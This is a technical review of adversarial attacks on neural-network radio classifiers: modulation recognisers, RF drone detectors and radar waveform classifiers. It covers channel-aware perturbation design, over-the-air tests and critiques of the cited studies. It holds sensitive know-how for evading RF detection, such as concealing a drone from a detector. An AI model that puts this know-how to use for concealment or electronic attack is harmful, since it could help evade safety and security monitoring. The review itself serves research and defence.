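Modulation recognisers classify short runs of I/Q samples, often just 128. Distance weakens an attacker's transmitted perturbation, and reflections shift its phase, before it reaches the receiver. The phase shift can make the attack fail, just as a jammer fails to cancel a radar echo if its signal arrives with the wrong phase. The first attacks on modulation recognisers did not model these channel effects.

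Kim and colleagues write the received samples *r* as

$$r = H_t\,x + H_a\,\delta + n$$

where *x* is the wanted signal, *δ* the perturbation and *n* the noise. *H*_t and *H*_a describe the channels from the transmitter and from the attacker. Each is a diagonal matrix that multiplies every sample by a complex number, whose magnitude is the channel's gain and whose angle is its phase shift. For the attacker's channel, this number is

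$$h = K\left(\frac{d_0}{d}\right)^{\gamma}\psi\; h_{\text{ray}}$$

*K* is a constant. The bracket is the path loss at distance *d*, relative to a reference distance *d*₀. The random factor *ψ* represents shadowing by buildings and hills, and *h*_ray represents Rayleigh fading, which occurs when copies of the signal arrive over many paths and reinforce or cancel each other.

The attacker may be the transmitter itself, which alters its own signal so that an eavesdropper misidentifies the modulation. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, call this a self-protect attack. The receiver then records

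$$r = H_t\,(x+\delta) + n$$

The transmitter has *x* in advance, and its signal and perturbation stay synchronized and undergo the same phase shift. But the intended receiver also gets the perturbation and may decode some of the message incorrectly.

A third party can also add interference from a separate antenna, and might do so to hide a friendly transmitter or to confuse a receiver that relies on automatic recognition. If it only wants to confuse the receiver, it doesn't need to keep the message readable. However, it has to predict what the transmitter will send and when, and its signal reaches the receiver through a different channel from the transmitter's.

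### Attacks without a channel

Research on adversarial attacks against modulation classifiers began with Sadeghi and Larsson's *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018). They trained VT-CNN2, a small convolutional network, on half of RML2016.10a and then attacked it. For each signal, their algorithm follows the gradient towards each wrong modulation in turn, uses a bisection search to find the smallest step that changes the label, and keeps the direction that needs the least power.

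When the perturbation was about as strong as the background noise, the network misclassified every signal at all three signal-to-noise ratios shown. Perturbations ten or more times weaker than the noise still reduced its accuracy considerably. However, the attacker in this digital-input test knew the exact received signal, including its noise, which no transmitter could know in advance.

Sadeghi and Larsson therefore also computed a universal perturbation. They collected the loss gradients of a sample of signals and took the first principal component, the direction along which the gradients vary most. At an SPR of 10 dB, this fixed signal halved the network's accuracy, a far larger drop than Gaussian noise of the same power caused. A version computed on a surrogate network with a different architecture worked nearly as well, even after a random circular shift, in which samples pushed off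 one end re-enter at the other. An attacker who transmitted the perturbation in a continuous loop would produce such a shift at the receiver, and so wouldn't need to synchronise with the transmitter. However, the surrogate was trained on the same data as the victim, and the perturbation still reached the network without passing through a channel.

Flowers and colleagues measured the advantage over noise more precisely. In a white-box test on a similar network, FGSM at an SPR of 10 dB pushed accuracy below random guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power, about six times as much, to do the same. This advantage is much smaller than the 24 dB that the idealised linear calculation gives for 256 inputs.

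The linear argument predicts that longer inputs are more vulnerable, and Flowers and colleagues found this too. They trained three copies of the network on windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples. With very weak perturbations, the longest window gave the best accuracy. Below an SPR of 15 dB, the order reversed and the shortest window did best.

### Noise, timing and frequency errors

Flowers and colleagues then simulated a self-protect attack, in which the perturbation passes through a noisy channel and an imperfect receiver. The simulation omits fading. It also omits amplifier distortion and the limited precision of the receiver's analogue-to-digital converter, both of which hardware tests include.

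Noise can undo the attack. In one example with BPSK, a modulation that sends one bit per symbol by switching between two opposite phases, the perturbation fooled the network at an SPR of 10 dB. Adding noise with half the perturbation's power restored the correct label on average. Noise did not restore the correct label in single examples of two modulations more complex than BPSK. In larger tests, noise made the attack less effective for three of the four modulations.

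The eavesdropper doesn't know where the attacker's 128-sample windows begin. At an SPR of 12 dB, moving the window by four samples, or half a symbol, raised the classifier's accuracy by 20%. The eavesdropper also has to estimate the signal's centre frequency. An error of 0.1% of the sample rate raised the accuracy by about 10%, even though the network had trained on errors up to ten times as large. Over 128 samples, such an error rotates the signal and the perturbation together by 46 degrees, but the attacker computed the perturbation for the unrotated signal. An attacker can prepare for timing and frequency errors by including them in the optimisation, as Xing and colleagues did for jamming signals, but the time shifts they allowed would be fewer than three samples in a window of 128.

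### Disguising a signal that a partner can still decode

The intended receiver has an advantage over the eavesdropper because it already knows the modulation. It filters the signal, takes one value per symbol and chooses the nearest point that the modulation allows. A perturbation causes an error only if it moves that value closer to a neighbouring point than to the correct one. The eavesdropper's network has no such fixed tolerance, and small changes spread over many samples can add up to a wrong label.

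The tolerance shrinks as the modulation uses more points. QPSK uses four phases and 8PSK uses eight, while QAM16 and QAM64 use 16 and 64 combinations of amplitude and phase. With an average symbol energy of 1, the distance from a point to the nearest halfway line is 1 for BPSK, sin(45°) for QPSK, sin(22.5°) for 8PSK, 1/√10 for QAM16 and 1/√42 for QAM64.

*The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (Hameed, György and Gündüz, 2019) tested this kind of disguise on eight modulations. The transmitter uses PGD to perturb its signal before sending it through a channel with noise but no fading. The perturbation has 7% of the signal's energy (an SPR of about 11.5 dB), so its typical amplitude is 0.27 on the scale above. The table lists these distances alongside a convolutional network's accuracy at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. The transmitter knows the network's weights.

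| Modulation | Bits per symbol | Distance to halfway line | Eavesdropper's accuracy, no disguise | Eavesdropper's accuracy, with disguise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BPSK | 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 76% |
| QPSK | 2 | 0.71 | 99.6% | 7% |
| 8PSK | 3 | 0.38 | 98.6% | 1.7% |
| QAM16 | 4 | 0.32 | 48% | 38% |
| QAM64 | 6 | 0.15 | 53% | 38% |

The disguise worked best for QPSK and 8PSK, where the perturbation was also smaller than the tolerance. It helped little with the two QAM schemes, which the network confuses anyway, and it harmed those signals most. The bit error rate for QAM64 rose severely. Of the three modulations not in the table, the disguise almost always hid GFSK, which shifts the frequency, and PAM4, which uses four amplitudes. The network still recognised CPFSK, another frequency-shifting scheme, 96% of the time. Its average accuracy over all eight modulations fell from 87% to 33%,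 compared with 12.5% for guessing. Random noise of the same size barely lowered accuracy.

Flowers and colleagues report how much extra transmission power is needed to offset the perturbation, for signals without error correction. With BPSK at an SPR of 8 dB, the transmitter needed about 2 dB more power to keep the same bit error rate. An eavesdropper with a clear signal then almost always chose the wrong modulation, but one with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB was still right 20% of the time. Lowering the SPR to 4 dB reduced that 20% to about zero, but the transmitter then needed about 4 dB more power, or two and a half times as much. With 8PSK, an SPR of 8 dB caused bit errors even without noise. This fits the distances in the table, since the perturbation's typical amplitude at that SPR is 0.40, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.38. With QAM16 at an SPR of 4 dB, about 16% of the bits were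 wrong.

A transmitter can reduce the damage by counting bit errors while it computes the perturbation. In one of Hameed and colleagues' methods, each step removes the part of the gradient that would change the bit error rate:

$$\nabla_o L = \nabla L - \langle \nabla L,\, d\rangle\, d$$

Here *d* is a unit vector in the direction in which the bit error rate rises fastest. The remainder raises the eavesdropper's loss without changing the bit error rate to first order. At signal-to-noise ratios of 12 dB and above, this method was as effective as the basic attack at hiding the modulation and caused far fewer bit errors, though QAM64 still had many more than with no attack.

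More error correction also helps. Hameed and colleagues normally sent three coded bits for every two bits of data. When they instead sent two coded bits for each bit of data, which cut the data rate by a quarter, one of their error-aware attacks left no bit errors in QAM64 at signal-to-noise ratios of 16 dB or more.

The eavesdropper can also improve its network. Hameed and colleagues trained it on signals with many noise levels, starting with the cleanest and gradually adding noisier ones. The network then recognised more than 60% of the disguised signals, even when the attacker could add the perturbation directly to the received data. The transmitter could lower this rate with a stronger perturbation and more error correction. Hameed and colleagues left adversarial training by the eavesdropper to future work.

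They argue that an eavesdropper who cannot identify the modulation is unlikely to decode the message. But with only eight candidates, an eavesdropper could record the signal and try to demodulate it in all eight ways. The disguise is more useful against a jammer or scanner that has to decide at once. Flowers and colleagues suggest that lower transmission power or a directional antenna may work better against an eavesdropper who already receives a weak signal.

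### The phase problem

For a third party, the phase difference between the two channels matters. Let *g*_j be the gradient of the loss with respect to sample *j*, written as a complex number with one part for I and one for Q. If the perturbation *δ*_j arrives through a channel *h*_j, the loss changes to first order by

$$\Delta L \approx \operatorname{Re}\sum_j g_j^*\,h_j\,\delta_j$$

Suppose the attacker ignores the channel and sends *δ*_j = *a g*_j, a scaled copy of the gradient, and the channel multiplies every sample by the same gain |*h*| and turns it by the same angle *θ*. Then

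$$\Delta L \approx a\,|h|\cos\theta\,\sum_j |g_j|^2$$

A phase error of 60 degrees halves the perturbation's effect, and an error of 90 degrees removes it. Beyond that, the perturbation helps the classifier. To compensate for a 60-degree error, the attacker has to double the amplitude, which takes four times the power. At a carrier frequency of 2.4 GHz, 60 degrees corresponds to a path difference of 2.1 cm or a delay of 69 picoseconds. An attacker who knows the receiver's position only to within half a metre therefore cannot usefully predict the phase.

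If the phase is completely random, it falls within 60 degrees of the right value a third of the time, so the attack occasionally works by luck. But cos *θ* averages to zero over a full circle, so no fixed perturbation can raise the average loss to first order. Any average gain must come from the curvature of the loss, for example if a perturbation raises the loss whether it is added or subtracted.

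The attack is even less effective if the phase changes independently from sample to sample. For 128 samples with gradients of equal size, the contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving 1/16 of the full effect. To first order, the perturbation is then no better than noise.

### Attacks that account for the channel

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues were the first to include the attacker's channel in the design of the attack, in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020), and they extended the work in a later paper on channel-aware attacks. Both papers use the VT-CNN2 classifier and the RML2016.10a dataset, mostly at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. Attacks that ignored the channel, like Sadeghi and Larsson's, barely reduced the classifier's accuracy at low perturbation power.

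The simplest correction is to divide each sample of the perturbation by the channel's gain, so that it arrives in its intended shape. This wastes power, because most of the budget goes to samples where the channel is weakest. Kim and colleagues do better by multiplying by the complex conjugate of the gain:

$$\delta_j \propto h_j^*\,g_j$$

Multiplying by the conjugate of the channel gain cancels the phase shift and puts the most power where the channel is strongest. For a given power, no other perturbation raises the loss more to first order. Suppose two samples have equal gradients and channel gains of 1 and 0.1. Dividing by the gain puts 99% of the power into the weak sample, and multiplying by the conjugate raises the loss five times as much as dividing does. In the simulations, the conjugate method was clearly better than division. A compromise between the two keeps the received perturbation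 close to its intended shape without putting so much power into weak samples.

The targeted version computes a perturbation for each of the ten wrong modulations, picks the one that would need the least power, and transmits it at the full power allowed. It is targeted only in a technical sense, since the attacker will accept any wrong label. The non-targeted version takes several small steps away from the true label, recomputes the gradient after each, and sends their sum as a single signal. With the conjugate correction, it outperformed every other attack at most power levels, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its freedom to move in any direction instead of only ten.

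All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the network, the received signal and the exact channel. Kim and colleagues relax these assumptions one by one. If the attacker knows only the channel's statistics, Kim and colleagues generate many random channels, compute an attack for each, and take the first principal component of those attacks. If the attacker doesn't know the exact signal, they apply the same method to 40 signals collected earlier.

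Knowing the channel mattered more than knowing the signal. The universal perturbation for a known channel caused more errors than an attack designed with the exact signal but only the statistics of the channel. At high power, it also did better than the division method with full knowledge of both. Attacks based on statistics alone recovered part of the effect, and a surrogate with the victim's architecture but different training data did about as well. When the surrogate had one extra layer, the attack was only about as effective at high power as one that did not account for the channel. Sadeghi and Larsson's success with an unrelated surrogate therefore does not carry over to this simulated channel.

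Learning the channel may be the hardest part in practice. If the victim also transmits on the same frequency, the attacker can measure the channel from that signal, because a radio path has the same gain and phase in both directions. The attacker can't do this if the victim only receives.

The simulated fading also affects these comparisons, because its gain changes within each block of 128 samples, whereas a real channel usually changes much more slowly. At a million samples per second, a block lasts 0.128 milliseconds. A car travelling at 100 km/h moves 3.6 mm in that time, which at 2.4 GHz changes the phase of any one path by about 10 degrees. If the gain is constant over a block, the two methods, dividing by the gain and multiplying by its conjugate, produce the same perturbation once both are scaled to the same power. Ignoring the channel also weakens the attack less in that case, because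 the channel rotates the whole perturbation by the same angle.

The simulations also do not show how powerful the attacker's transmitter would have to be. With the attacker at ten times the reference distance and *γ* set to 2.7 for an urban area, the path-loss factor multiplies the amplitude by 0.002, a power loss of 54 dB. Engineers normally apply this exponent to power, which would give a loss of 27 dB. The papers report the perturbation's strength relative to the noise but do not specify whether this is its strength at the attacker's antenna or at the receiver.

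### Several antennas or several receivers

*Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) gives the attacker a choice of several channels. Adding separate attackers who split the same total power did not lower the classifier's accuracy. The attackers were not synchronised, and each aimed for its own wrong label, so their signals did not reinforce each other.

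A single attacker did slightly better with two antennas than with one when it sent the whole block through the better antenna. It did much better when it chose the antenna with the strongest channel for each sample, and more antennas improved the attack further. Gaussian noise sent in the same way remained ineffective, so the gain in received power alone does not explain the result. The advantage of choosing per sample again depends on fast fading, because in a slow channel the same antenna would be best for the whole block.

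In theory, an attacker can do better still by using all antennas at once and setting their phases so that the signals add up at the receiver. With two equally good antennas, this doubles the received power for the same total transmitted power. Kim and colleagues tried something similar, giving more power to antennas with better channels, but it did only about as well as a single antenna. This may be because of how they divide the power. In the published algorithm, the antennas' amplitudes are shares that add up to one, so two equal antennas each transmit at half the amplitude a single antenna would use. Together they produce the same amplitude at the receiver as the single antenna, using only half the permitted power.

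Several receivers make the attack harder. In the channel-aware study by Kim and colleagues, a perturbation designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. To fool both with a single transmission, they add up the channel-corrected gradients for all *m* receivers, with weights *w*_i:

$$\delta \propto \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,H_i^*\,g_i$$

This joint design worked better than adding together perturbations computed separately for each receiver, when an attack counted as successful only if both receivers were wrong. Equal weights were best when the channels had the same statistics. Otherwise, the receiver with the weaker channel needed the larger weight.

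An attacker who targets several receivers with one signal must split the power among them. If the best perturbations for *m* receivers are unrelated and equally strong, their sum at fixed power has only 1/√*m* of the effect on each receiver that a perturbation made for that receiver alone would have. Restoring the full effect takes twice the power for two receivers and ten times the power for ten. The attacker also needs an up-to-date measurement of every channel.

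## Over-the-air tests against modulation recognisers and drone detectors

A simulated channel weakens and rotates a perturbation but usually leaves out the radios at either end. A hardware test includes their oscillators, amplifiers and converters, as well as the software that selects which stretch of signal the classifier receives. A paper with "over-the-air" in its title may not include a hardware test. Kim and colleagues, for example, use the phrase for attacks over simulated fading.

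### What real radios add

Each radio derives its carrier frequency from its own oscillator, and no two oscillators run at exactly the same frequency. The resulting carrier-frequency offset makes the received I/Q samples rotate steadily. At a carrier frequency of 5 GHz, a difference of one part per million is 5 kHz. If a classifier takes 1,024 samples at 10 million samples per second, its window lasts about 0.1 milliseconds, long enough for the samples to rotate by about half a turn. Ordinary oscillators often differ by more than one part per million. If the attacker and the wanted transmitter are separate radios, their signals rotate at different rates, so a perturbation can have the right phase at the start of the window and the opposite phase at the end.

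Separate radios also start transmitting at unrelated times. A receiver typically waits for a rise in energy or a known preamble and starts the classifier's window there. The attacker cannot know exactly where the window will start, and the perturbation may shift it by raising the energy early.

Delayed reflections of a signal, known as multipath, can also change a perturbation's shape. At 10 million samples per second, a wave travels 30 metres between samples. In a small room, the strongest echoes therefore arrive within about one sample of the direct signal and mostly change its overall strength and phase. Outdoors, an echo whose path is 150 metres longer arrives five samples late and adds a delayed copy of the perturbation to the original.

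Amplifiers flatten a signal's peaks when they run near full power, which distorts a computed waveform and spills power into neighbouring frequencies. At the receiver, automatic gain control scales the incoming signal to fit the range of the analogue-to-digital converter. The scaling leaves the signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR) unchanged, but a strong signal elsewhere in the band can lower the gain so far that the converter rounds a weak perturbation away.

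### Early work on recordings and simulated channels

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, noted that it was unclear whether radio perturbations would survive transmission. They considered a transmitter that disguises its signal from a reactive jammer, which attacks only the signals it recognises. In their experiment, FGSM cut a network's accuracy on four modulations from 99.9% to 48%. However, they fed synthetic signals to the network digitally, without sending them through air, a cable or a channel emulator.

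*Targeted Adversarial Examples Against RF Deep Classifiers* (2019), by Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and Joshua Morman, adds real recordings of Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and ZigBee, a low-power standard for small devices. The Carlini-Wagner attack could make a network mistake one of these for another but did not fool a conventional demodulator. The abstract describes perturbing the recordings but not transmitting them, so the result probably doesn't show whether the attack works through a radio channel.

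In *Hacking the Waveform*, Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020) transmitted computed signals between real radios to attack a network that fingerprinted five transmitters, but they only simulated their attack on modulation recognition. The simulation used the 2018 release of RadioML, which has 24 modulations and windows of 1,024 samples, and a network with an accuracy of 60%. The white-box attacker repeated a short waveform continuously, so the waveform did not have to line up exactly with the victim's signal. The attack cut the accuracy to about a third of its original value without fading, and to about half with fading and a strong signal. They compare these results with no attack, not with noise of equal power.

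Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, account more fully for the lack of synchronisation. They argue that an attacker would need tight coordination with the victims to control the phase at the receiver, so they rotate each perturbation by a random angle. They also train a network to generate many different universal perturbations, because a receiver that knows part of the transmitted signal could estimate a single repeated perturbation and subtract it. When the receiver did not use this defence, the generated perturbations were no more effective against modulation recognition than a single universal one. The preprint's modulation recognition experiments are simulations that include noise and the random rotation, but no frequency offset, multipath or real equipment.

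### Two radios a few metres apart

In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) ran what they believed was the first hardware test on modulation recognition. PGD is too slow to run on each window when a radio sends millions of samples per second, so they computed universal perturbations in advance, either one for all signals or one for each modulation. The transmitter then only had to add the perturbation to its signal.

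They rotated the training signals by random angles while computing the perturbations, and found this crucial for success on a physical channel. When the phase is random, a fixed perturbation can raise the average loss only through the loss's curvature, which a single-gradient attack ignores.

Sandler and colleagues transmitted the signals over the air at 5 GHz, across distances of 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres), with one further test at 16 feet without a line of sight. They connected the two radios' clocks by cable to remove the carrier-frequency offset, which they considered outside the scope of their work. The test therefore includes real amplifiers, converters and indoor echoes, but excludes this offset, one of the effects most likely to disturb a raw I/Q classifier.

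In the main experiment, one radio sent the signal and the perturbation together. The perturbations remained effective at every distance. The classifier's accuracy was 5.4% lower on clean signals sent over 4 feet than on simulated ones, and 3.7% lower on perturbed signals. As the distance increased beyond 4 feet, the received power fell by 11.8 dB, but accuracy changed by less than 1% for both clean and perturbed signals.

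This stability is understandable because the SPR does not change with distance when the signal and the perturbation come from the same antenna. Quadrupling the distance weakens both by about 12 dB in free space. The RadioML signals also had a signal-to-noise ratio above 25 dB before transmission, and at a bandwidth of 10 MHz, echoes in a room would not have changed the waveform's shape much.

Sandler and colleagues used better controls than most studies in this literature. They transmitted Gaussian noise of the same magnitude as the perturbations, and also the perturbations with their samples in random order. On a second dataset, made up of signals they had generated themselves, the original perturbations reduced accuracy substantially, but neither control did. The network had classified more than 99% of these signals correctly in software.

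They also measured the effect on a friendly receiver, with the perturbation 14 dB below the signal (4% of its power). Averaged over all the modulations, the bit error rate was less than 1% higher than with noise of the same power. This comparison doesn't show how many errors the perturbation adds to a clean signal. The simulated receiver also used the known transmitted signal to recover timing and phase, whereas a real one has only a preamble or pilot symbols.

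In a final experiment, a separate radio transmitted the perturbation at random times, and the attack became only moderately less effective. This is the most direct evidence that a universal perturbation does not need synchronised timing. However, the team owned only two radios, so the victim's radio also had to transmit the wanted signal through a second antenna. The wanted signal and the receiver therefore shared a clock, and Sandler and colleagues do not report removing the cable to the attacker's radio. They also do not give results for this experiment at different distances.

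A universal perturbation is less useful for imitating a particular modulation. In the software tests, targeted universal attacks pushed signals towards a few labels, mainly one form of amplitude modulation, almost regardless of the attacker's target. PGD did much better but needs the signal in advance. An operator who only wants to avoid a jammer that reacts to BPSK may not care which wrong label the classifier assigns.

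### Hiding a drone from a radio detector

In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) attack systems that turn the whole 2.4 GHz band into a spectrogram and run an image object detector on it. The object detector draws a box around each burst of transmission and labels it with the type of drone. The attacker wants to hide one type while the detector still finds the others, so that the operator does not notice a general failure.

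Four of the five detectors are versions of YOLO, which finds and labels all the objects in an image in one pass. The fifth is Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. The team trained the detectors on shielded-room recordings of four drones: a Mavic 2 Zoom, a Mavic Pro, a Mavic Air and a Matrice 600. The team also mixed recordings digitally to imitate several drones flying at once.

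The attack computes a universal perturbation directly in I/Q samples. One term of its loss lowers the detector's confidence in correct boxes around the target drone's bursts, and the other penalises changes in the detector's scores for other drones. The spectrogram computation and the detector are both differentiable, so the attack can optimise the samples by gradient descent and doesn't have to find a radio signal that matches an edited spectrogram.

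In each training step, the attack shifts the waveform by a random time before adding it to a recording. A separate transmitter can then loop the waveform continuously, without knowing when the drone will transmit. Guesmi and Alouani's shift-tolerant radar perturbation uses the same principle, though they tested it only in software.

Phase matters less here than it does for a network that receives raw I/Q samples. Suppose one cell of the spectrogram contains the drone's signal *S* and the perturbation *D*, with a phase difference *θ*. The cell's power is

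$$|S+D|^2=|S|^2+|D|^2+2|S||D|\cos\theta$$

In a cell without a drone signal, *S* is zero and the phase has no effect. These cells are also the easiest to change, because the spectrogram uses a decibel scale. If the background is 30 dB below the drone's signal and the perturbation is 10 dB below it, the perturbation brightens an empty cell by about 20 dB. It changes the level of a cell containing the drone's signal by at most 3.3 dB. The attack may therefore work mostly by filling the gaps around the drone's bursts, much as a false echo can add a peak to an empty cell of a range profile without precise phase control.

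Frequency offsets also matter less. Gazit and colleagues sample at 122.88 million samples per second and compute each spectrum from 1,024 samples, so each cell is 120 kHz wide. At 2.45 GHz, even a frequency error of 10 parts per million shifts the perturbation by only a fifth of a cell. The attack's success over the air is therefore weak evidence that it would work against classifiers that use raw I/Q samples.

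The table shows results for the Mavic 2 Zoom, the drone the paper concentrates on. Average precision (AP) summarises how completely and accurately a detector finds the drone across all confidence thresholds. A perfect score is 1. The software results and the noise baseline are for an SPR of 10 dB. The last two columns give the share of signals missed over the air.

| Detector | AP, no attack | AP, white noise | AP, perturbation added in software | Target missed over the air | Other drones missed over the air |
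| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv5 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 99.9% | 6.8% |
| YOLOv8 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 99.9% | 2.9% |
| YOLOv9 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 71.5% | 3.4% |
| YOLOv11 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 99.9% | 5.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 90.3% | 6.9% |

For the hardware test, Gazit and colleagues placed all the drones 3 metres from the antenna and adjusted the attack's transmission power to match the received level in the software test. The attack raised the detectors' miss rate for other drones' signals by at most 3.2 percentage points.

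The over-the-air and software measurements are not comparable, even though the attack looks much stronger over the air. The missed-detection rate uses a fixed confidence threshold of 0.4. A perturbation that lowers the detector's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 makes it miss every signal at that threshold, but AP can stay fairly high if the true signals still score above most false alarms. The defender could then recover some of the missed signals by lowering the threshold, but this would also cause more false alarms. Missed-detection rates at several thresholds would show how many signals could be recovered this way.

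The perturbation's success also depends on what the attacker knows. In software, a perturbation made with full access to the detector reduced the AP to between 0 and 0.08. The perturbation in the table came from surrogates of all five architectures, so the attacker in the hardware test had already trained against the victim's architecture. When the researchers left that architecture out of training, the AP was between 0.33 and 0.64. Even then, the surrogates had learned from recordings in the same collection as the victim's, made with the same drones and receiver.

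Results for the other drones were more mixed than the hardware results suggest. With perturbations from all five surrogates, the AP for the Matrice 600 ranged from 0.03 to 0.80. The Mavic Pro still had an AP of 0.90 on YOLOv5 and 0.92 on Faster R-CNN, so the attack probably had little effect in those two cases.

### Class or channel

In the software test, white noise of equal total power does not hide the drone. White noise spreads its power evenly over the whole band, so if the computed signal concentrates its power in a tenth of the band, it is 10 dB stronger there than the noise. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that ordinary interference, concentrated in the right frequencies, would do some of the same damage.

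This is a serious possibility because the target drone always used the same channel, while the three others chose their channels independently. A perturbation that merely disturbed the target's channel would suppress the target and leave most other signals alone, just as one tuned to the drone's type would. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could transmit random noise with the same spectrum and timing as the computed signal, or put a different drone on the target's channel. Sandler and colleagues' shuffled control leaves a similar ambiguity, because shuffling the samples flattens the spectrum.

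Gazit and colleagues report no noise baseline for their over-the-air tests. They compare attacked recordings with clean ones made just before or after, because real transmissions never repeat exactly. A rate of 99.9% implies at least several hundred signals, but these all came from one equipment setup and are not independent trials.

### The count of earlier hardware tests

Gazit and colleagues claim that only two earlier studies ran physical experiments, but they cite three papers for this. These are the study by Sandler and colleagues, a 2023 conference paper by Shtaiwi and colleagues on real-time attacks against a modulation classifier, and *Targeted Adversarial Examples Against RF Deep Classifiers*, which apparently perturbed recordings without transmitting them.

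Without that paper, the count for modulation recognisers would return to two. The claim would still be wrong for radio classifiers in general, because Restuccia and colleagues had tested an attack on RF fingerprinting with real radios in 2020. The paper also describes over-the-air tests of fingerprinting attacks as unexplored. It does not cite RAFA, an attack by Liu, Xu and colleagues in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*. RAFA is designed for unsynchronised devices and real channel effects in communication and sensing systems.

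### Range, motion and unfamiliar receivers

The two hardware tests are good evidence that an attacker does not need synchronised timing. In both, a universal perturbation sent from a separate transmitter still caused many errors. They also show that a perturbation can survive ordinary radio equipment and the echoes of a small room. It remains unclear whether perturbations against raw I/Q classifiers also survive realistic frequency offsets, because the only test here of a modulation recogniser of that kind connected the clocks by cable.

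Neither test went beyond 5 metres. In free space, a drone's signal is about 50 dB weaker at 1 kilometre than at 3 metres. At that distance, the perturbation may be close to the background noise even if its strength relative to the drone's signal is unchanged. Sandler and colleagues found in software that enough noise makes universal perturbations completely ineffective, and that PGD withstands noise better. Distance also makes the drone harder to detect without any attack, so a field test would have to compare detection with and without the attack at each range.

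The SPR also depends on where the attacker's transmitter is. If the drone carries it, the SPR stays roughly constant as the drone flies. If it is on the ground, the SPR falls by 6 dB every time the drone doubles its distance from the detector. An attacker on the ground who sets the power for one drone position will therefore have too little when the drone is closer and too much when it is farther away, and too much may block the drone's own control link.

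Doppler shifts are a smaller concern. At 20 metres per second, a drone's 2.45 GHz signal shifts by about 160 Hz, far less than the 2.45 kHz that an oscillator error of one part per million causes. Motion is more likely to cause trouble by changing the echoes and the angle of the antennas. Channel hopping may be even harder to handle, because the attacker's transmitter has to follow the drone from channel to channel or cover several channels at once. Gazit and colleagues avoided hopping to isolate the effects of transmission.

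An unfamiliar receiver would probably be the hardest test. In the drone study, surrogates and victims used the same sampling rate, spectrogram settings and brightness range, and the researchers tested the attack at the same distance they had used to record the training data. A different product might divide the band into wider cells, average several spectra or set its brightness scale from the current noise level, each of which would change how the perturbation appears in the image. Repeating the attack with another manufacturer's receiver and a detector trained on someone else's recordings would measure how much of the 71.5% to 99.9% depends on the shared set-up.

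## Tests on emitter identification and radio fingerprinting

Modulation recognisers and drone detectors sort transmissions into broad categories. An intelligence unit that picks up a radar signal wants to identify the type of radar and, ideally, the individual set, so that it can follow one ship or missile battery from day to day. The radar's operator can interfere with one of these tasks more than the other.

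| Task | What the classifier uses | What the operator can change | What the hardware determines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the type of radar | Timing, width and frequency of a series of pulses | Almost all of it, as far as the radar's job allows | The available frequencies and power |
| Recognising the modulation inside a pulse | Samples or a spectrogram of one pulse | The waveform | How faithfully the amplifier reproduces it |
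| Identifying one transmitter | Small deviations from the ideal waveform | Only what digital distortion can add or cancel | The deviations themselves |

### Pulse timing

The best clue to a radar's type is usually its pulse repetition interval, the time from one pulse to the next. *Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization* (2023) lists six basic patterns, including constant, randomly jittered and staggered intervals, and links them to different radar functions. Public data are rare because the parameters of real radars are confidential, so the paper simulates ten emitters. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (2020) describes recognition from the interval alone as possible, although lost and spurious pulses make it harder.

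An operator can change the interval between pulses in software, but shortening it reduces the distance the radar can measure without confusion. At an interval of 1 millisecond the limit is 150 km, because an echo from farther away arrives after the next pulse has left. At 0.2 milliseconds the limit is 30 km. Within such limits, the operator can copy the timing of a harmless navigation radar, which is ordinary deception and doesn't require computing a small perturbation.

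A third party can only add pulses. The classifier in the 2023 paper was trained on simulated data that contain 40 spurious pulses for every 100 genuine ones and omit a fifth of the genuine ones, so a few random extra pulses should do it little harm. Pulses computed to mislead it might do more, but there seem to be no published attacks on classifiers of this kind.

### Modulation inside the pulse

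Attacks on waveform classifiers have mostly been tested in simulation. In *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023) study how a radar could make an enemy receiver misidentify its waveform. They simulated linear chirps, Barker codes (which flip the phase in a fixed pattern) and Costas codes (which hop between frequencies) at signal-to-noise ratios from −10 to 10 dB. The receiver turns each signal into a colour spectrogram and passes it to an image classifier.

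An edited spectrogram image lacks the phases needed to convert it back into a signal for transmission. Ma, Zhu and colleagues therefore backpropagate through the colour mapping to the real and imaginary parts of the spectrogram, change those, and apply an inverse transform to obtain a signal. This supplies the phases, but the altered values in overlapping windows may still conflict. The paper does not make clear whether the success rates come from spectrograms recomputed from the final signal.

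When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, this attack succeeded on 80% to 100% of the signals. Against four networks the attacker had not seen, its success rate averaged 59% over 20 combinations of surrogate and victim, and a variant that edits the picture directly averaged 63%. Of these 40 transfer results, 21 are within one percentage point of 66.7%. With three equally common classes, a network that assigns every picture to the same class is wrong two thirds of the time. The perturbations may therefore have pushed the victim networks towards a single class, so that only one of the three waveforms was labelled correctly. Single-step FGSM also came close to 66.7% against two of the four victims. A control with random noise would show whether any unfamiliar texture has this effect, but Ma, Zhu and colleagues report none.

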